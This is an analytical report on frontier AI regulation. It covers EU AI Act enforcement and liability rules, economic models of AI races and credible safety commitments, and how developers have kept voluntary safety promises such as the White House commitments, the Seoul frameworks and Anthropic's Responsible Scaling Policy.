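The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission confirms the date in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Through the AI Office, it can demand information, evaluate a model, impose fines, require a company to reduce risks, and request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office says it starts with technical discussions with companies and uses its formal powers only if those fail.

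The European Commission has unusually strong powers to evaluate AI models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, officials may ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. They can make the company switch off logging that would show what they tested. They may appoint outside experts, and must consider whether an expert had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. No American state agency has comparable powers under the three frontier-model laws.

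*Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, while a single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million. The Commission can impose a fine if it finds that a company intentionally or negligently broke the rules, misled officials or refused them access to a model. The company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

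The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises, copy records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. National authorities still supervise medical devices and other products with their own safety laws.

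This work takes skilled staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned in 2025 that the office would lose the best candidates to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute if it relied on ordinary EU hiring.

### High-risk systems: who does what

One annex to the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring, biometric identification and policing. Another lists product laws. If one of those laws requires an outside body to assess a product, AI that is the product itself or a safety component of it is high-risk. Many medical devices meet this test.

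Most of the obligations fall on the provider. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces part of Article 16, which requires a provider to put the system through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, before selling it. The provider must then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity), register the system where the Act requires it, keep logs, and correct faults that emerge later.

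For medical devices, the check is part of the assessment under device law. A "notified body", an organisation that a government has approved for the task, often carries out this assessment. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. The maker of a hiring tool will therefore certify its own product, and nobody outside the company has to examine its claim before the tool goes on sale.

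Deployers have lighter duties than providers, and these mostly concern how they use the system. Under *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk, it must suspend its use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when a system on the list of sensitive uses helps to make a decision about them.

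According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Fine-tuning, or even customised prompts, could have this effect, according to the website agentliability-eu. That is plausible for fine-tuning a general chatbot to diagnose patients, but a bank that adjusts the tone of a credit tool's letters has hardly modified it substantially.

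Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for leaving such a customer with duties it could not meet. The final Act addresses part of this criticism. The original provider must now give the new one documentation, information about known failures and technical access, and since the Omnibus it can be fined if it doesn't. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single line in the terms of service might be enough, and the customer would then again have duties it could not meet.

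### Which dates moved

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on listed high-risk uses would have started.

| Duty or power | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
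| High-risk duties, listed sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the new duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same design, so a company that sells one unit of a diagnostic tool in July 2028 can go on selling that design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

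### Are the rules too heavy or too vague?

Companies have complained about both, and the EU has partly agreed. In the preamble to the Omnibus, it acknowledges that the burden was "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were late. It also acknowledges that the definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems were high-risk. The new definition excludes AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people.

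The Commission replies that model developers who sign the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they prove compliance some other way. For regulated products, EU lawmakers add that the Act covers problems that older product laws don't, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Companies can build the new checks into their existing quality systems, and the Commission must publish guidance on this by 1 August 2027. The Commission can also relax duties where a product law already gives equal protection.

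The reply is fairly convincing on burden, at least for the largest developers. The chairs of the safety chapter wrote it for only 5 to 15 companies, most of which already published safety frameworks. They also warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updates it. The reply would then be less convincing. The critics have a better point about vagueness. The Code relies on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state of the art", and a company cannot be sure what they require until the AI Office or a court applies them. Such wording helps a regulator keep up with the technology, but it also gives a well-funded company more room to dispute a fine.

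### Suing over a defective AI product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a cut-off that a correction in May changed from 9 December. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

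All software counts as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model developer can be liable for a tool that another company built. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. Liability is joint and several, and no contract can remove the injured person's rights.

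A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Because the company usually holds the evidence about an AI system, the directive gives courts two ways to help claimants meet the burden of proof.

Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them, and can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

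A court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

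Companies also have defences, chiefly that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of private property or data. A person who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring tool has no claim under it.

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those other claims. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI, according to a negotiating text from the Council of the European Union. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts across the EU could have ordered developers and deployers of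 high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that a proven fault caused the system's output. Without the directive, the rejected job applicant and anyone who wants to sue a deployer for using AI carelessly depend on whatever help national law gives.

### A missed tumour

An American company trains a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A European company uses the model to build a tool that reads lung scans, and in September 2028 starts selling the tool as a medical device that requires outside assessment. A hospital buys it. The tool misses a tumour, the radiologist relies on the result, and the patient's treatment begins a year late.

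By then all three organisations should have kept records. The model developer must have documented the model and told the toolmaker about its limits. If it signed the Code, it must also give the AI Office a framework and a model report. The toolmaker needs technical documentation, a completed conformity assessment, instructions for human oversight, and a written agreement with the model developer on what information and technical access the developer provides. The hospital must have kept the tool's logs and assigned trained staff to oversee it.

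If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the toolmaker, then any importer or distributor and the national authorities. The toolmaker reports the injury under medical device law, which has its own reporting system. The model developer may depend on the toolmaker to tell it that its model was involved. Once it knows, it has 15 days under the Code to report to the AI Office, or ten if the patient dies.

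The patient would do best to sue the toolmaker, as manufacturer of the finished product. The toolmaker might reply that every diagnostic tool misses some tumours, the same excuse that Cooper and colleagues imagined for a skin-cancer detector. The directive doesn't settle whether a single error within a published error rate is a defect. The patient would want the test records to see whether the tool did worse on similar scans, and the court could order the toolmaker to produce them.

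The patient can also sue the model developer, but the developer has a defence if the defect came from the tool's design. It could argue that a general model was never fit to read scans unaided and that the toolmaker should have added checks. The hospital counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the tool or sold it under its own name. Otherwise, the patient would have to prove negligence under national law, perhaps by showing that the radiologist had no training in the tool's known errors. The withdrawn directive would have helped the patient most with this claim.

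In either case, the evidence may be gone before the patient sues. The directive gives the patient three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the hospital only has to keep its logs for six months. If the patient discovers the missed tumour after a year, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the record of what the tool displayed.

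If the toolmaker had begun selling the same tool in 2027, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply until the tool's design changed significantly, or until August 2030 if it was intended for public hospitals that count as public authorities. The patient could still sue under the new directive, but could not rely on a breach of those duties to establish a presumption of defect. The breach would have to be of other safety rules, such as those in medical device law.

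## The theory of credible safety promises

The American frontier laws and the EU's Code of Practice both let developers write much of their own safety standard. Such a standard does little good if the company abandons it as soon as it becomes a burden. Suppose a company promises in January to run a certain safety test before every release. No release is near, so the promise is easy to make. In June, the test would delay a new model by two weeks, and a rival is about to launch a competing model. The company would now rather not be bound by its promise, and anyone who foresaw this in January had little reason to believe the promise.

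A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect the promiser to keep, because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Economists call the difficulty of making such a promise a commitment problem.

### Why a company might want to be sued

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". It gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so is unconvincing. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, his claim becomes true. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is above his $20,000 limit, so the seller must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

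Promises need something similar. Schelling noted that textbooks list being sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because few banks would lend to a company that nobody could sue. He wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". He contrasted this with a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet but has no way to make the promise binding, so the kidnapper cannot safely release him.

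A commitment also fails if the promiser can talk someone into cancelling it. The seller of the house could pay the buyer's betting partner a small sum to call off the bet. A safety promise that managers make only to their own board has this weakness, since the board may be as keen to launch the model as they are.

Loopholes do similar damage if others can see them. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published on the day of a major revision in February 2026. Many people had the impression that the framework bound the company more firmly. The revision removed unilateral commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer,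 Jared Kaplan, as saying that these made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Finally, someone has to be able to tell whether the company kept its promise. Where nobody can observe the conduct, Schelling thought the parties would have to tie the bargain to something they can observe, as an employer pays a salesman for sales instead of effort. Outsiders cannot see how hard a developer's testers tried to break a model. They could count the days that outside testers had access to it, but a company could then provide those days while making the access useless.

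### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitive pressure that Kaplan described. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

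A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

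*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

All the teams would prefer a safer outcome than the equilibrium. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team's expected payoff in this model. In the two-team example, it is 0.25 at equilibrium and 0.5 if both teams choose complete safety, so both would be willing to promise complete safety. But if one team kept the promise and the other secretly cut its safety to 0.8, the cheating team would win 68 per cent of the time. Its payoff would rise to 0.544, the honest team's would fall to 0.32, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to almost 14 per cent. A team that expects the other to cheat has no reason to keep its own promise.

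How much the risk of disaster restrains competitors depends heavily on who would suffer from it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster hurts everyone equally, but the risk still restrains the teams somewhat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the competitors' calculations, so they race however large it is.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a more hopeful case, in which a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. Two safe teams earn 59 points each. Against a safe rival, a team that ignores safety earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and the rival earns 5.4. Mutual safety becomes an equilibrium once the chance of disaster from unsafe development reaches about 51.5 per cent, because 121.6 multiplied by the remaining 48.5 per cent is about 59.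 Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, it is also an equilibrium for both teams to ignore safety. Each team in this range wants to be safe if the other will be, so the teams need to believe each other's promises, but nobody has to enforce them. Below 51.5 per cent, belief isn't enough, because a team that expects its rival to be safe still earns more on average by ignoring safety.

All of these models greatly simplify the real market, where several companies sell similar AI systems at once and no one knows whether the race has a finish line. They are useful for showing which way competition pushes companies, but their percentages are not forecasts. They suggest that one job of the law is to make companies bear more of the cost of the risks they take.

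### How large a penalty has to be

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Both the size of the punishment and its probability enter this calculation. For a company that neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake, the same reasoning gives a condition for keeping a safety promise:

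*G* < *pF* + *R*

Here *G* is what the company would gain by breaking the promise, *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, and *F* is the penalty. *R*, an addition to Becker's model, is the loss of reputation and trade that the company expects, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $2.6 billion every two weeks, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a promised test would delay a release by two weeks, and that skipping it protects 1 per cent of the revenue from those weeks, or about $26 million. If *p* is one half and *R* is zero, the penalty must exceed about $52 million. This calculation overstates the gain from skipping the test, because part of the protected revenue would go on the cost of serving customers.

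| | Largest penalty | Expected penalty if *p* is one half | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh $26 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | Over 100 per cent |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | Over 100 per cent |
| EU, 3 per cent of turnover | About $2 billion | About $1 billion | About 1.3 per cent |

The EU row assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, based on annual revenue of four times the quarterly figure. The Commission could impose far less, but a fortieth of the maximum would roughly meet the condition. California's maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of the company's revenue, so it would not deter this breach even if detection were certain, unless the state could count the breach as dozens of violations.

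Damage to reputation could easily make up the difference. In the Californian case, *R* has to be only about $26 million, less than 0.04 per cent of a year's revenue at the same rate, and losing a few large customers might be enough to reach that.

The condition is much harder to meet when the company fears falling behind competitors. If a delay threatened a tenth of a quarter's revenue, skipping the test would protect $1.7 billion, and even the largest European fine would be too small to deter the company if the chance of punishment were one in two. An official who can stop the release can remove that gain, so the size of the fine no longer matters.

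Becker's analysis also explains why governments like large penalties. Catching more offenders requires more police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be a huge penalty that the state rarely imposed. But Becker noted that judges and juries may become unwilling to convict if penalties are too harsh. He also cited studies of seven American felonies in which the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of punishment did. Those studies concerned crimes such as burglary and robbery, so they are weak evidence about technology companies. But once a fine reaches its statutory cap, officials can increase *pF* only by improving detection.

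### Liability or regulation

The prospect of paying damages gives a company another reason to be careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) compared liability with safety rules and identified four factors that decide between them:

- whether companies or officials know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether the victims would actually sue
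- what each system costs to run

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the first three into equations. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that faces only liability ignores any harm it won't have to pay for, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of the company's assets.

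Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, its model could cause $1 trillion of harm, and victims would sue half the time. Its expected liability if the harm occurred would be $50 billion, a twentieth of the harm, so it has reason to take only the care that a $50 billion harm would justify. A court could award the full $1 trillion, but the threat of damages above $100 billion would have no further effect because the company would already be bankrupt.

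Harm that nobody can trace is a separate problem, because *q* is then close to zero and even the richest company has little to fear. Shavell had in mind pollution and health risks, where the damage is widely dispersed or its source is unclear. With AI, a criminal might plan an attack using one of several chatbots and then delete the conversations, so the victims would not know which company to sue.

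Safety rules avoid both problems, since they apply whether or not a victim sues or the company could pay. But in Shavell's model, officials know only the average risk and must set one standard for everyone, so companies that pose little danger spend too much on care and the most dangerous ones spend too little. Combining rules with liability is often best, because officials can set a more modest standard and the fear of liability pushes the riskier companies beyond it. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and companies can always pay. If either condition fails badly enough, liability adds nothing to the rules.

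The damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets, which favours rules, but developers know far more than officials about their own models, which favours liability. Disclosure laws can narrow this gap in knowledge. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) regard reducing uncertainty about the risks as arguably the main task of frontier regulation for now. As an example of a uniform rule that misjudges risk, they note that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies might also design models to stay just under such a threshold, so Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers, for instance those that spend above a certain amount on research, than individual models.

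Shavell's model assumes that courts judge correctly. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that courts make errors. Companies then avoid some useful activities because they cannot predict the outcome of a lawsuit. The paper proposes that officials set safety standards in advance. Compliance would sometimes protect a company from liability completely and sometimes only reduce what it pays. For AI, this would make sense only with a demanding public standard. If following a self-written framework were enough, as a developer might like in California, each company could decide for itself what it had to do to avoid liability.

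### Is an outside forum necessary?

Some people hold that a safety promise can't be believed unless whoever makes it is accountable to an outside forum. Even if such a forum is necessary, it may not be sufficient. California's attorney general is one, yet in the example above a company could still profit from breaking its promise.

A safety promise is credible even without an obvious regulator or court when the company wants to keep it anyway. For example, a developer has its own reasons to protect its model weights, since rivals could use a stolen copy. Promises that cost more than they bring in are harder to make credible without outside enforcement, but there are several ways to do it.

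Schelling thought that people can stake their reputation on a promise only if both the promise and the outcome become public. A promise to publish a system card with every model meets this condition because anyone can check whether the card appeared, but outsiders can't see whether a company kept a promise about internal testing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a team that ignores safety earns nothing in a round if someone exposes it, because customers reject its product. The model assumes a probability of exposure. In reality, an employee, a journalist or an investigator has to expose the team, and often needs legal protection or legal powers to do it. Reputation also matters only to a company that expects to need it later, so a company that believes its next model will decide the race has less to lose.

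**Corporate structure.** *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) suggests that developers could become benefit corporations, whose charters include a public purpose, or make binding commitments that change their directors' duties. One such proposal is the Windfall Clause, under which a company agrees in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. If companies shared the benefits of success, losing the race would hurt less. In the two-team race, halving enmity lowers the risk of disaster from 50 to zero per cent if nobody knows who is ahead, and from 67 to 42 per cent if everyone does. But a company would sign the clause years before it had to pay, so somebody must be able to sue for the money. The outside forum here is a court, and a charter that only insiders can enforce is not a credible promise to outsiders.

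A company can also send a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for a company that didn't mean what it said. Holding back a finished model for a month could be one, if outsiders knew that the model was finished. A signal is evidence of what the managers intend today, but they may change their minds or lose their jobs. An irreversible act is more reliable. Schelling's example is two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and then destroy its military usefulness. Similarly, a developer that deleted its only copy of a dangerous model could not release it later, and no court would have to enforce the promise. This is an exception to the claim, although outsiders would still need evidence that no other copy existed.

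**Reciprocal promises** are the most serious challenge, because states have kept some arms control agreements with no authority above them. Brundage and colleagues list successes including bans on blinding lasers and landmines, and restraint over neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Each state complies because it expects the others to build the weapon if it cheats. Brundage and colleagues think such agreements work best when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, few states have to take part and each can check on the others. They also list failures, such as the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

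In these agreements the rival acts as the forum. It can inspect, judge and retaliate, and the cheat cannot dismiss it. But if AI companies enforced a safety agreement this way, each would answer a rival's cut in testing with a cut of its own, and the public would bear the extra risk. A fine punishes the cheat without making another company's model more dangerous. American antitrust law can also complicate agreements between competitors, even for good purposes.

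Schelling suggested that parties who don't trust each other divide a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, either may cheat after the other has paid, but if they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Two developers could similarly exchange test results one model at a time, each stopping if the other did. This works less well for a decision that can't be divided, such as whether to release the first model of a dangerous kind.

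The last alternative is to make claims technically verifiable. Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can test against evidence. They recommend tools such as records of how a company built a system, precise measurement of computing power, and secure hardware. In principle, a rival or a customer could use such evidence without legal authority. But the evidence may be confidential, so they also want outside auditors with privileged access. They regard private audits as a complement to government regulation. They concede that verification alone would not ensure responsible development, because some important claims cannot be verified and someone still has to align companies' incentives with the public interest. Under the deterrence condition, verification raises the chance of detection but supplies no penalty.

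A promise that is expensive to keep therefore seems credible only if outsiders can find out whether the company kept it, unless a breach is physically impossible, and if breaking the promise would leave the company worse off than keeping it. A legal forum can meet both conditions, but so can the alternatives, so the claim is too strong as a general rule. The claim is much closer to the truth for a promise to run expensive internal tests during a race, because customers can't see the tests, rivals would retaliate by taking more risk, and the company may never face the same choice again.

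### How enforcement can backfire

Companies may be less candid about a model's capabilities if acknowledging them triggers burdensome requirements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy. Under the old version, finding that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. This pressure came from a voluntary policy, and legal penalties for missing safeguards could increase it.

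The deterrence condition applies to concealment too. If declaring that a model had reached a threshold meant a two-month delay, and the delay cost 1 per cent of revenue, honesty would cost the company in the earlier example about $113 million. Concealment would have to cost more than that. A law can help by punishing companies more heavily for hiding a result than for getting a dangerous one, and by giving outsiders enough access to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Schelling's advice to attach threatened penalties to visible acts also applies, because officials can establish that a company failed to run a test much more easily than they can prove what its staff privately believed about a model.

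Enforcement can also discourage ambitious promises, as it may under California's SB 53. This is less of a problem under a law with a minimum standard, such as the vetoed SB 1047, because a developer that weakened its own safety framework would still have the same legal duty.

*Racing to the Precipice* also warns that disclosure can increase risk. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk in the two-team example rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival has more reason to cut corners. But when there is little enmity and little difference in skill, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Real developers also learn a lot about each other from the products they sell. Even so, the result is a reason for companies to send details of unreleased models to officials in confidence, while publishing what they did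 to make those models safe.

A law that binds only some developers could also let the others get ahead. Anthropic argues in its revised policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Brundage and colleagues likewise note that AI development is global while much of the relevant regulation is national. This is a better argument against promises that bind one company than against law in general. The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that sell models in Europe, so a developer that follows them knows that its rivals in that market are bound too, though it may still worry about competitors that never sell there.

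## How companies have kept their voluntary promises

AI companies made safety promises to governments and the public well before any law required them to. If the theory of commitment is right, they should mostly keep the promises that are easy to fulfill or that anyone can check, and neglect the others. Several groups have compared the promises with what the companies later did, or at least with what they published about it.

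### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for instance, to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), guard their model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

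In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (AIES 2025) tried to check from public material whether 16 companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company scored a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

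The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models mostly got full marks |
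| Public reporting on models | 64% | Every company reported what its models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed kind of risk |
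| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last figure is uncertain. Wang and colleagues also give it as 17 per cent, apparently because they score Palantir at zero in one place and at full marks in another. Protecting model weights has the lowest score either way. The top figure is inflated, but the eight companies that do make audio or images still averaged 84 per cent.

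These results fit the theory fairly well. Every company described what its models can do, which is also good advertising. Few could show that they had given a safety team real authority or let officials examine a model, both of which are more of a burden.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had never promised to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting. They also have a good reason not to detail how they protect model weights, since this could help a thief. But at least one company did satisfy each of the items on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53 per cent is therefore closer to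 the share of promises that an outsider could confirm than to the share that companies kept.

It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories scored 24 points higher than the next eight, and having two more months to produce evidence hardly explains that gap. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway.

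Some companies rated their own records higher than the researchers did. Meta believed it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was public. Salesforce credited itself for a programme that pays people who find security flaws, but it didn't specify that the programme covers its AI systems. The commitments were vague enough to allow both readings, and no forum existed to settle which was right.

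### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

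Outsiders can easily check this promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list apparently compiled after the deadline, lists four of the original sixteen companies (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) as having published nothing. Two later signatories, 01.AI and Minimax, had also published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That leaves ten of the original sixteen with a framework of the promised kind, a better record than for most of the White House commitments.

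METR's comparison of the first three frameworks found that all of them set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. They were much less definite about oversight. METR describes the companies as intending to "explore" accountability mechanisms, such as monitoring by third parties or boards. A later edition, which covers more companies, describes intentions to "implement" both internal and external oversight. This wording is firmer, but it still describes intentions, and oversight by a company's own board is not external.

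The frameworks also differ considerably. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains, not only catastrophes, while xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders should be able to check a numerical threshold more easily than a general description of danger, provided the benchmark measures that danger.

Companies are still making such promises. In November 2026, ten companies and six countries signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed on no shared limits for risk, so each can still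 choose its own thresholds, as it could after Seoul. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, it would have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic later described the October 2024 version as keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place.

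These passages included no exception for competitors' actions, although the company had reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It acknowledges that the old policy bound the company "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, the term means models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

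- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

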